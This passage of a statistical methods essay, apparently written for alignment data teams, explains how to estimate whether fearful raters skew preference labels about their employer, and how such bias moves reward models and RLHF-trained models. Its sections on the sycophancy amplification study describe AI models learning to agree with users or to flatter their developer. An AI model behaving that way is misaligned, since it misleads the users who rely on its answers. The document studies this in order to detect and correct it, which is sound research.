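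### When the belief question is inaccurate

The correction also depends on how well the company measures belief. Some raters may misread the question or click the wrong answer. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, show that random mistakes of this kind make the scaled effect too large, because they shrink the gap that researchers divide by. They give a simple correction:

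true effect = calculated effect × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of people holding the belief who report it, and specificity is the share of people not holding it who say so. If both are 95%, the corrected effect is 16.7 × 0.90 = 15 points.

This formula assumes that mistakes are equally common in both groups, but fear could easily make them unequal. A contractor who thinks the anonymous form is a trick has good reason to tell the company that she trusts it. If only 60% of the anonymous group really believe the promise, instead of the 80% who say they do, the belief gap is 40 points and the effect is 10/0.4 = 25 points. Jiang and Ding show that when errors differ between the groups, the calculated effect can even have the wrong sign.

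Belief is also a matter of degree. A rater who thought there was a 90% chance that someone could trace her, and now thinks there is a 60% chance, may feel a little braver, but a yes-or-no question would record no change. Suppose 2 of the 10 points come from raters like her. The formula counts those points as part of the effect on the 60% who changed their answer to the belief question, so it overstates that effect, which is actually 8/0.6, or about 13 points.

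This problem can be large. In *Coarsening Bias*, Marshall (2016) studied how late secondary education affects voting for the British Conservative Party, using reforms that kept pupils in school longer. When he recorded only whether people had completed high school, and ignored the years before that, the estimated effect was three times too big. A company can avoid this by asking people how likely they think they are to be traced, on a scale from 0 to 100, and reporting the effect per 10 points. Marshall adds that the unscaled effect may be preferable when the effect differs greatly between levels. Such differences seem likely for fear, since the step from "almost certainly safe" to "completely safe" may matter more than any other.

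Dropping everyone who didn't believe what their form said would undo the random assignment and can cause a large error. The named group would lose its most trusting 20% and the anonymous group its most distrustful 20%. Suppose nobody is afraid, and 80% of the distrustful, 20% of the trusting and 50% of everyone else would choose the critical output. After the exclusions, 57.5% of the named group and 42.5% of the anonymous group would choose it. Anonymity would appear to reduce criticism by 15 percentage points even though it had no effect on anyone.

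Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, also show that dropping these subjects, a common practice, can cause serious bias. They argue for analyzing the data without dropping anyone, and they provide a way to calculate a range for the effect among people who would pass the check in every condition. Their method extends one that researchers use for missing answers.

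### Missing answers

The percentages so far describe contractors who answered. Suppose 60% of the people invited to the anonymous version did so, compared with 48% of those invited to the named version. Each group of 100 invited contractors then produced the following for a typical sensitive pair:

| | Named group | Anonymous group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the critical output | 20.2 | 32.4 |
| Chose the polite output | 27.8 | 27.6 |
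| Gave no answer | 52.0 | 40.0 |

The number of polite choices is almost identical. It may be that nobody lied, and that the named form led 12 critics in every 100 people to stay silent while everyone else answered as they would have anonymously. It is equally possible that the named form led 12 people who liked the polite output to stay silent, and that far more critics gave false answers than the 12-point difference suggests.

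In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) developed a way to calculate how much this uncertainty matters. He studied an experiment that randomly decided who could enrol in Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. He wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also changed who had a job. A simple comparison of wages would therefore have compared different groups of workers.

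His solution is to work out how many extra people appear in one group and remove that many from it in the two most extreme ways. In the company's experiment, the extra people make up this share of the anonymous answers:

(0.60 − 0.48) / 0.60 = 0.20

Nobody knows which 20% they are. If all of them chose the critical output, removing them leaves 34 critical choices out of 80, or 42.5%. If all of them chose the polite output, removing them leaves 54 critical choices out of 80, or 67.5%. The named group's figure is 42%, so the effect is between 0.5 and 25.5 percentage points.

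This range applies to people who would answer either form. It relies on random assignment and on the assumption that anyone willing to answer under her name would also answer anonymously. Someone who wants credit for her work, or who throws away unsigned forms because they look suspicious, would violate that assumption.

Researchers can drop the assumption, but the resulting range is usually too wide to be useful. In this example, as few as 8 in every 100 people might answer under both forms, because the 48 who answered by name could include all 40 who would have ignored the anonymous form. Those 8 people could have chosen anything, so the range would run from −100 to +100 points. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, proposes a weaker version of the assumption and a second assumption, about the shape of the outcome distribution, that narrows the range. The second assumption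 looks less promising for a choice between two outputs, because a distribution over only two values has almost no shape.

The effect on everyone a company invited, including people who answer neither form, is even more uncertain. The missing people in one group might all have chosen the critical output, and those in the other group the polite one, so the effect could be anywhere from about −40 to +52 points.

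### Why missing answers can outweigh everything else

The 25-point range is wider than the effect the company is trying to measure, and wider than the correction for disbelief, which added about 7 points. Recruiting more contractors wouldn't narrow the range, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't show what the missing people would have chosen. Both ends of the range are also estimates, so sampling error adds to the uncertainty.

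Subtracting the neutral pairs doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. To apply the method to the difference in differences, researchers can give each rater a single score based on one sensitive pair and one neutral pair. The score is 1 if she chose the critical output but not the reference output, −1 if she did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They then calculate the effect twice, once without the highest 20% of the anonymous group's scores and once without the lowest 20%. If 20% of that group scored 1 and 29% scored −1, the 10-point effect could be anywhere from about −17 to +33 points.

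The width of the range depends mainly on the gap between the response rates, not on how many people failed to answer. For a single pair, the width is usually the gap divided by the lower response rate, which here is 12/48, or 25 points. If making answers traceable reduced responses by only 2.4 points, the average in the health surveys that Perneger and colleagues pooled, the rates would be 60% and 57.6%, and the range would be about 4 points wide.

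Lee's own results from the Job Corps study show the same thing. About 90 weeks into the study, wages were missing for 54% of people, but the estimated effect on wages still lay between 4.2% and 4.3% because employment was almost equal in the two groups. When he instead filled in the missing wages at four years with the most extreme plausible values, the range was about −75% to +80%.

Equal response rates are therefore reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have dropped out of each group. The named form might lose frightened critics while the anonymous form loses as many people who feel no obligation to finish. Lee suggests comparing the background characteristics of those who answered in each group. If the response rates match but the named group contains many more long-serving contractors, for instance, different people probably dropped out.

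Background information can also narrow the range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes how to calculate the range separately for different kinds of people and combine the results. With a two-way choice, this helps only if trimming would use up one kind of answer in some group. For example, if just 5% of new contractors chose the polite output, researchers can't remove 20% of them by assuming that all the extra people preferred politeness. To find such groups, the company would need information that strongly predicts opinions about its safety record, which it probably can't collect without alarming people.

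It is much better to prevent the gap. The company can assign the forms after people agree to take part, and try harder to reach a random sample of those who stop. Nearly all paid contractors might finish, but among ordinary chatbot users, missing answers could easily be the largest source of uncertainty.

The 12-point contrast still matters, because the named form produced a set of labels with fewer critical choices than the anonymous form. That difference would affect a reward model whether people lied or stayed silent. The range matters when the company wants to say how many people gave false answers, or what its raters as a whole prefer.

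Dividing by the change in belief doesn't remove the problem either. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) shows that such estimates are biased when researchers keep only people selected by something the treatment affected. The company would have this problem if fear determined who stayed long enough to answer the belief question.

### How many labels and raters

An effect is usually statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To find a real effect 80% of the time, known as 80% power, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which leaves room for an unlucky sample. For a comparison of two percentages near 50%, this gives the number of independent labels in each group:

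n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (2.8 / effect)²

Detecting an effect of 5 percentage points requires 1,568 labels in each group. Detecting an effect of 10 points requires a quarter as many.

Labels from the same rater are not independent, so the required number of labels must be multiplied by the same factor as for repeated votes, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of labels per rater, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater, called the intraclass correlation. If each rater provides 20 labels and ρ is 0.10, the factor is 2.9, and each group needs about 4,550 labels from 228 raters.

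| Labels per rater | Raters per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| 20 | 228 | about 4,550 |
| 100 | 171 | about 17,100 |

Asking each rater for more labels soon stops helping much. Going from 20 to 100 labels per rater would require nearly four times as many labels in total but reduce each group by only 57 raters. Even with unlimited labels from each rater, reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take at least 157 raters per group, so a company with 200 contractors can't do it by asking each one for more labels.

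The number of pairs also limits precision. If the effect of fear varies between sensitive pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with 20 pairs has a standard error of at least 2.2 points when researchers generalise to other pairs of the same kind. Adding raters makes the estimate for those 20 pairs more precise, but it can't reduce the standard error below 2.2 points. It is therefore better to use many pairs and have each rater judge a random selection of them.

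### Why the difference in differences needs more

A difference in differences combines four percentages instead of two, and each adds random error. With 1,568 independent labels behind each percentage, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as for the simple comparison, which uses the sensitive pairs alone. Matching the simple comparison's precision takes 3,136 labels per percentage, or 12,544 in total, compared with 3,136 in total for the simple comparison.

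In an equivalent example from Data Colada, a study with 80% power to detect an effect in one setting has only 51% power to show that the effect disappears in a second setting, if every group stays the same size. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, each group has to be four times as large to keep 80% power. A study that began with 100 people then needs 800, because adding the second setting also doubles the number of groups.

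The company can use fewer raters because each one judges both sensitive and neutral pairs. If a contractor tends to prefer blunt answers about everyone, this affects both sets of choices and cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. Suppose each rater judges 20 pairs of each kind. Detecting a 5-point difference in differences then takes about 142 raters per group if their habits are the same on both kinds of pair, and about 455 if their habits on the two kinds are unrelated.

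Planning for close to 455 is safer, because a contractor's opinion of her client probably has little to do with her opinion of an old kettle maker. In this less favourable case, with only 228 raters in each group, the company's 10-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The scaled estimate of 16.7 would have a margin of about 8, even if the company knew the belief gap exactly.

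Comparing fear between different kinds of raters is harder still. Suppose the effect is 12.5 points among contractors with one client and 7.5 among an equal number with several. The average effect is 10 points and the difference between the groups is 5. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the difference has twice the standard error of the average effect. Here the difference is also half as large as the average effect, so detecting it as reliably requires cutting its standard error to a quarter, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people. The factor depends on how large the difference is relative to the average effect. If the effect were 20 points in one group and zero in the other, a sample large enough to detect the average effect would also be large enough to detect the difference.

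Without the extra people, an experiment with 80% power for the average effect has about 10% power for a difference between subgroups half that size. If such a difference is statistically significant anyway, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference. A company that tests enough subgroups would probably find one that seems very afraid, and it should be very doubtful about that result.

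### A regression with rater and pair effects

Researchers can do the whole calculation in one regression, which also handles raters who judge different numbers of pairs:

log-odds of Y = a + b·A + c·S + d·(A × S) + rater effect + pair effect

Y is 1 if the rater chose the critical output of a sensitive pair or the reference output of a neutral one. A is 1 for the anonymous form and 0 for the named form, and S is 1 for a sensitive pair and 0 for a neutral one. The rater effect allows for some people favouring blunt answers in general, and the pair effect allows for some critical answers being better than others.

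The coefficient d is the difference in differences, measured in log-odds. Without the rater and pair effects, the company's percentages give a = 0.45, b = 0.08, c = −0.77 and d = 0.40. Adding those effects usually makes d somewhat larger, for the same reason that pooling different pairs made a change of 1.0 look like 0.53. With this coding, b is the effect of anonymity on neutral pairs, although readers often mistake such a coefficient for the average effect on all pairs.

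The model should also let a rater's habits differ between sensitive and neutral pairs, and let anonymity affect each pair differently. If researchers leave these terms out, they assume that all raters react alike and that anonymity affects every pair equally, and the margin of error for d will probably be too small.

Researchers can convert the result back to percentage points by using the model to predict every choice under both forms, averaging the predictions and subtracting. They can also fit a linear regression with the same A, S and A × S terms. If the data are balanced, the A × S coefficient equals the 10-point difference. The standard errors still have to allow for repeated raters and repeated pairs. The linear regression is easier to explain and makes a good main result, with the log-odds model as a supplement.

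Rater effects can't identify fear without the experiment. The model can't distinguish a contractor who always picks the polite answer out of fear from one who simply likes politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument about unstable preferences: a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for annotators and items could absorb much of the inconsistency in preference data, but different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. Random assignment provides the missing information because it makes each type of contractor equally common in both groups on average.

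### What to fix in advance and what to report

Almost every step above involves a choice that could make the effect look larger or smaller. Before collecting any data, the company should write down:

- which pairs are sensitive, which are neutral, and which output in each counts as critical or as the reference
- whether the main test uses percentage points or log-odds
- how the analysis treats skipped pairs, people who leave and people who fail the manipulation check
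- the exact belief question, and how its answers enter the correction for disbelief
- the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and the numbers of raters, labels and pairs needed to detect it
- any subgroups it will compare, and which answer each of them would consider safe

The report should give the four basic percentages with the number of raters and labels behind each, so that readers can redo the subtraction. It should also give the response rate and the answers to the belief question in each group. The unscaled difference in differences and its margin of error should come first, because this estimate relies on the fewest assumptions. The correction for disbelief and the range for missing answers can follow. If the range includes zero, the company should say so next to the main result. A table of results for each pair would show whether two or three unusual comparisons produced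 most of the effect.

### Reading a null result

Suppose a second company runs the same experiment and finds a difference in differences of 2 points, with a margin of error of 5. The result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the raters are unafraid, because the data are compatible with anything from −3 to 7 points. If the company decided beforehand that 5 points would matter, the experiment has not ruled out an important effect. With a margin of 2, the range would be 0 to 4 points, and the company could reasonably say that any effect on these pairs was too small to matter under these two forms.

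Even a precise null result is informative only if the forms changed what people believed. Suppose 50% of the anonymous group and 40% of the named group thought their choices were untraceable. Dividing a 2-point difference in responses by that 0.10 difference in belief gives an effect of 20 points with a margin of error of about 50 points, so the experiment shows almost nothing about fear. If indirect questioning also finds many more critics than the anonymous form did, both groups were probably hiding their opinions.

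The company should also look at each pair and each subgroup that it specified in advance, because opposite fears can cancel out and some pairs leave little room for an effect. These explanations become less likely if the belief gap was large, response rates were similar and the critical share had plenty of room to rise. With a margin of error of 2 points instead of 5, the second company could then report that any effect of fear on its contractors' answers to these pairs was probably below 5 points. It still couldn't say that nobody was afraid, because some contractors may have been afraid and answered honestly anyway.

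## Applying the estimate to a whole preference dataset

The invented experiment, with its effect of 10 percentage points, covered a few hundred contractors and pairs that researchers had picked. Suppose the company also has a preference dataset of 100,000 labels from the past two years and wants to know how far fear has distorted it.

### From a 10-point effect to 480 labels

The company needs to know how many of the dataset's labels concern sensitive pairs, which channel each label came through, who the raters were, and whether they thought anyone could trace their choices.

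Suppose 6,000 of the labels, or 6%, concern sensitive pairs, and 80% of those (4,800) came through an identified channel, such as a named account. If the raters who gave these 4,800 labels reacted like the experiment's named group, a net 10% of them, or 480, shifted from the critical output to the polite one. This is less than 0.5% of the dataset, but it lowers the critical output's share of the labels on sensitive pairs by 8 percentage points (480/6,000), from 52% to 44%.

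With 228 raters in each group, the 10-point effect had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the net change could be from 240 to 720 labels. The total number of false labels could be higher than the net change, because the effects of opposite fears partly cancel out. If frightened critics skipped comparisons instead of lying, their labels are missing from the dataset and can't be corrected.

Reading all 100,000 pairs to find the sensitive ones would be impractical, so the company would probably use software to sort them. Suppose the software sorts 95% of the sensitive pairs correctly, and 95% of the others. It will flag 5,700 of the 6,000 labels on sensitive pairs, but it will also mistakenly flag 4,700 of the remaining 94,000. Applying the 10-point effect to 80% of the flagged labels would give 832 changed labels instead of 480. People should therefore check a random sample of both the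 flagged and unflagged pairs.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analysts usually have the prompts, responses and labels, and often timestamps, but they can't count on having rater IDs and rarely know anything about working conditions. Even the company's own logs won't record whether raters thought they could be traced unless somebody asked them at the time. In the experiment, 80% of the named group and 20% of the anonymous group thought so, a gap of 60 points. If only 50% of the dataset's raters thought so, that would be 30 points more than the anonymous group. The effect would then be about 5 points instead of 10, provided that the form affects choices only through this belief.

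### Reweighting by rater and by pair

The dataset may also contain a different mix of raters. Suppose the experiment had equal numbers of contractors with one client and with several, and fear had the effects given earlier, 12.5 points in the first group and 7.5 in the second. In the dataset, contractors with one client supplied 80% of the identified labels on sensitive pairs:

| Contractors | Share of the experiment | Share of the dataset's labels | Weight | Effect |
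|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 12.5 points |
| Several clients | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 7.5 points |

Each weight is the share in the dataset divided by the share in the experiment. The reweighted effect is 0.80 × 12.5 + 0.20 × 7.5 = 11.5 points, or 552 labels. The shares must be of labels, not people, because a few contractors may have supplied most of the data. A small experiment may not estimate the subgroup effects well enough for this adjustment.

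Applying the experiment's percentage-point drop to every sensitive pair in a dataset would overstate the effect of fear. Researchers choose pairs on which fear could have a large effect, but a real dataset contains many on which nearly everyone agrees. If fear lowers the log-odds of choosing the critical output by 0.40 on every sensitive pair, an output that 52% of raters would otherwise choose loses 10 percentage points. One that 20% would choose loses less than 6 points, and one that 5% would choose loses less than 2.

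Weighting can't make up for people who were absent from the experiment. If some labels came from the company's own employees and the experiment included only contractors, the company has to guess how the employees reacted. A very small group is nearly as serious a problem. If contractors with one client made up 2% of the 456 people in the experiment, nine people would determine most of the estimate.

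Weights can't correct for unrecorded differences either. For example, the company may have dismissed an outspoken contractor shortly before the experiment, after most of the dataset had been collected. The people who agreed to take part may also have been braver than those who declined. An effect measured among contractors judging ready-made pairs is especially weak evidence about chatbot users rating answers in their own conversations.

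### What the changed labels do to a model

The correction changes only 480 of 100,000 labels, but they all concern the same few subjects, so it can reverse which output scores higher on those subjects. Suppose raters judged one sensitive pair only through the identified channel, with the same shares as in the experiment. The recorded critical share of 42% gives a score gap of log(0.42/0.58) = −0.32, so the reward model scores the critical output below the polite one. The corrected share of 52% gives a gap of +0.08, so the reward model scores the critical output above the polite one.

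When developers train the language model to score higher, they usually apply a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because a reward model is less reliable for unfamiliar outputs. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the old ones. Training tries to maximise:

average score − λ × KL divergence

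Here λ is the penalty coefficient, and a smaller λ lets the scores change the model more. If training finds the exact maximum, the odds of producing output A instead of output B change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / λ]

With λ = 0.1, the recorded and corrected labels lead to very different models:

| | Recorded labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the critical output | 42% | 52% |
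| Score gap, critical minus polite | −0.32 | +0.08 |
| Old odds of the critical output multiplied by | about 1/25 | about 2.2 |
| How often the model picks the critical output, if it began at 50% | 4% | 69% |

The last row counts only cases where the model produces one of these two outputs. The coefficient strongly affects the result. With λ = 1, the old odds change by factors of 0.72 and 1.08, which few users would notice.

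A 5-point margin of sampling error puts the corrected share between 47% and 57%, and the score gap between −0.12 and +0.28. The company can be fairly confident that fear lowered the critical output's score, but less confident that honest raters would have ranked it first.

All of this assumes that the reward model fits the share for this pair exactly and that training reaches the maximum. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so what raters said about other companies may move its scores towards or away from the true ones. Real training also stops short of the maximum.

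### How training amplifies raters' bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same idealised formula in a more general analysis. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. The paper shows that if raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher, and training then makes them more common. The paper has no data on fear, but the mathematics would also apply to polite answers about an employer.

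The rest of the dataset offers little protection against this bias. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can create a difference in score between the two types. In the company's case, a mixed pair has one critical answer and one polite one. In the idealised analysis, each prompt has its own scores, so 94,000 labels on other subjects can't dilute a bias in the answers about the company's safety record.

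The relevant quantity is the average log-odds across mixed pairs, which depends on the strength of the preferences as well as the number of wins. Suppose the polite answer gets 60% of the choices in each of nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so polite answers score slightly lower overall even though they win nine pairs out of ten. A company that only counts which output usually wins could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

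Training changes the mix of critical and polite answers most when the starting model already gives both fairly often. If the model almost never criticises the company, feedback from frightened raters can't make it much more polite.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the predicted link between scores and behaviour, though it doesn't show why the original raters chose as they did.

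Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply similar reasoning to strained raters. They propose a hypothesis and a plan for auditing models, but report no measurements of any shift in raters' choices.

### Why averaging removes some errors and keeps others

Suppose raters aren't afraid, but each clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. A true critical share of 52% becomes 0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 48% = 51.6%, because the errors in each direction nearly cancel out. The score gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.06, but the critical output stays ahead, and more labels make its lead clearer. Fear instead lowers the measured share to 42%, so more labels increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

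Correlation among raters' judgments makes directional errors harder to measure. People who work for the same contractor agency may hear the same rumours and fear the same manager. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes estimates of it much less certain. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

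The usual test of a reward model, which checks how often it predicts labels that developers have set aside, would probably miss the problem. If the same frightened raters supplied those labels, a model that always favours the polite output will match the labels on 58% of the sensitive comparisons, while one that always favours the critical output will match only 42%, even though 52% of raters actually prefer the critical output.

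A reward model's accuracy is a poor warning sign of wrong training labels, even when the test labels are clean. Wu randomly swapped some of the labels in a dataset and trained two reward models on it. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in score between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

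Which labels change can matter more than how many. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the closest pairs, the useful signal almost disappeared. Swapping the same number on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Fear may also do the most damage on close pairs, because a few changed votes can reverse their labels. But Wu's swaps didn't consistently favour one kind of answer, so the result doesn't measure how large the effect of fear would be.

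### Calibrating with anonymous labels

The company could correct the dataset by sending a random sample of comparisons to an anonymous form and the rest through the usual channel, then using the difference to adjust the identified labels. This repeats the earlier experiment on the company's ordinary work. Because the raters and pairs come from the dataset being corrected, the company has to make fewer guesses about whether the result applies. However, the sample can't fully represent labels from two years ago unless raters' fears have stayed the same.

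*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest existing method, which is for labels made by AI systems. Developers increasingly use these in place of human labels. An AI judge labels a large dataset, and people label a small sample. The method calculates the training error on that sample with each set of labels, then subtracts the average difference from the training error on the large dataset.

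If the kinds of answers in the small sample differ from those in the large dataset, the method reweights the sample to match. As with raters, this works only if the two overlap, because a kind of answer that is common in the large dataset but almost never appears in the sample gets a very large weight.

To test the method, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. In a task of writing positive film reviews, the model trained on the uncorrected mixture beat its starting version 83.9% of the time. The method raised this to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% achieved with entirely clean labels. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the method would remove a bias caused by fear, because the errors were random and another AI model supplied the "human" labels for this task.

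In the company's version, identified labels would take the place of the AI's labels, and anonymous labels the place of the people's. An AI judge can label any pair on request, but a contractor who has already judged a pair under her name can't judge it afresh on an anonymous form. Different contractors would have to supply the two labels, so the company could compare only their averages. The correction also treats the anonymous labels as the truth, including any errors raters make because they distrust the form or answer carelessly.

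The size of the anonymous sample limits the estimate's precision. With 1,000 independent anonymous labels on sensitive pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, however many identified labels the company has. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also concerns AI-made labels, describes a general version of this limit. It proposes using only part of the correction when the trusted sample is small, which leaves some bias but reduces random error.

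Applied to a single percentage, their formula gives the anonymous labels this weight:

weight = bias² / (bias² + variance)

With a bias of 10 points and only 100 anonymous labels, the standard error is 5 points and the weight is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so the company would correct 8 of the 10 points. Compared with correcting all 10, this lowers the average squared error by a fifth but leaves a bias of 2 points against the critical output. For errors caused by fear, that seems a bad tradeoff, since the company could collect more anonymous labels instead. The weight also depends on the true bias, which the company would have to estimate from the same small sample.

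### Adding the channel to the reward model

A reward model can also estimate the effect of the channel while it learns the scores. For each sensitive pair, the company could use:

log-odds of choosing the critical output = r(critical) − r(polite) − c × T

T is 1 for an identified label and 0 for an anonymous one, and c measures how much the identified channel favours the polite output. In the invented experiment, c is about 0.40. After training, the company discards c and keeps the scores.

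This works only if the company has comparable labels from both channels. If every label were identified, raising both the critical output's score and c by 0.40 would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so the choices could not determine either value. Even with both channels, c will include other differences between them unless the company assigned labels to channels at random. Using a single value of c also assumes that fear shifts every sensitive pair equally.

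Existing models with similar terms were built for other problems. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to add the reliability of each source to the Bradley–Terry model. One includes the chance that a source reports the right answer, and the other weights score differences differently for each source. Both can handle a careless or hostile rater. But if two outputs have equal scores, both models predict a 50–50 split, while frightened raters would still favour the polite output. The company therefore needs a term like c, which shifts choices in one direction.

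Terms for individual raters can't separate fear from a liking for politeness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, cites the broader limit that when raters have different preferences, choices between two answers aren't enough to work out the mix of preferences. Rankings of three or more answers can help, but a frightened rater can falsify a ranking too.

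### Training methods for random errors

Some training methods allow for incorrect labels without asking where they came from. Many of them modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a version called robust DPO, which assumes that a known share ε of labels has flipped at random:

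corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

The loss is the training error that DPO minimizes. For a single pair, the formula has the same effect as replacing the recorded share with (share − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With a recorded critical share of 42% and ε = 10%, this gives 0.32/0.80 = 40%, which is further from the true share of 52%. Random flips move every share towards 50%, so the formula corrects for them by moving the share away from 50%. Here fear has lowered the share from above 50% to below it, so the formula lowers it further.

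*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows flips to be more common in one direction than the other and can be used without knowing the error rates. The paper proves that the method preserves the correct ranking of outputs under certain assumptions, including that the error rates are the same for every pair. Fear breaks this assumption because it affects comparisons of answers about the company but not comparisons of bread recipes.

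No choice of loss can solve this problem by itself, because honest raters and frightened ones can produce the same 42%.

Tests of these methods support this. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that two standard corrections slowed the loss of performance but didn't prevent it. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) also tested flips that consistently favoured shorter answers. Once these reached 20%, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose result changes easily when the model changes slightly, performed better. Nobody seems to have tested it on errors caused by fear. It might miss a preference for polite answers that appears in thousands of labels, because the results for those pairs might be stable.

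### Deleting labels or changing the channel

If the company deleted the 4,800 identified labels on sensitive pairs, the reward model would have only 1,200 labels from which to learn what makes a good answer about the company, and it might rely on whatever it had learned from other data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested a similar approach, removing all training examples affected by a bias towards formatting such as lists and bold type. This reduced the bias only partly, and the reward model did substantially worse on a general test.

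For future data, changing how the company collects labels is better than any of these corrections. Sensitive pairs make up only 6% of the dataset, so collecting new anonymous labels for all of them would cost much less than replacing the whole dataset. The company should mix in neutral pairs, because raters who saw the anonymous form only for questions about the company would conclude that their answers were dangerous. Anonymity would still have drawbacks, such as careless labeling.

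Introducing a new channel doesn't correct the labels already collected, and some raters may not trust it. The company could keep a small random share of comparisons on the old channel for a while, as long as it tells raters truthfully which channel they are using. Labels from the two channels would then show whether the change made a difference and how to calibrate the older data.

### Datasets with no randomised condition

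Most existing datasets have no anonymous group that chance selected. A company can still look for signs of fear in them.

The company could begin by taking every pair in which only one answer criticised it and counting how often people chose that answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made a similar count for other features in 2,500 examples from a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A low figure for critical answers might reflect fear, but those answers might also have been worse.

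Rewriting answers makes the comparison fairer. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer while trying to keep the rest the same, then compared people's choices with those of reward models and AI judges. The models disagreed with the human majority about 39% of the time. People slightly disfavored the exaggerated features, while a strong reward model clearly favored them. The company could add a criticism of itself to an otherwise similar answer and see whether the score fell. Even a large fall wouldn't prove that raters disliked criticism, because reward models can exaggerate patterns in their data.

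The researchers reduced the disagreement to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. To correct for fear in the same way, the company would have to decide how often answers that criticize it should win. Without an experiment, it has no good way to choose that number, and it has an interest in choosing a low one.

Comparing labels from named and anonymous channels can be misleading when people choose their own channel. Suppose 52% of raters prefer the critical output and everyone answers honestly. Critics are more likely to choose the anonymous form, so they supply 840 of its 1,200 labels. The critical share is then 70% on the anonymous form and 47.5% on the named one, a difference of 22.5 points even though every label is honest. Fear may explain why critics chose the anonymous form, but adjusting the named labels to remove the difference would make the dataset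 less accurate.

Channels can also differ in other ways, such as when one serves contractors and the other the public, or when the company used one for older, clumsier model outputs. The comparison is more convincing if the same kinds of people judged the same pairs in both channels and their judgments differed between channels only on sensitive pairs. Even then, unrecorded differences between the channels could explain the result.

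A sudden change in the rules is more informative. If the company began requiring named accounts on 1 March, it could check whether the critical share fell that week on sensitive pairs but stayed level on neutral ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for similar jumps around changes to instructions or contractor policies, and for gradual changes during a rater's session. They recommend allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, and acknowledge that such patterns alone don't establish the cause. For example, a news story about the company in the first week of March could produce the same fall.

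A difference found this way is a good reason to run a randomised comparison on the same subjects, but it is too weak a basis for changing the labels.
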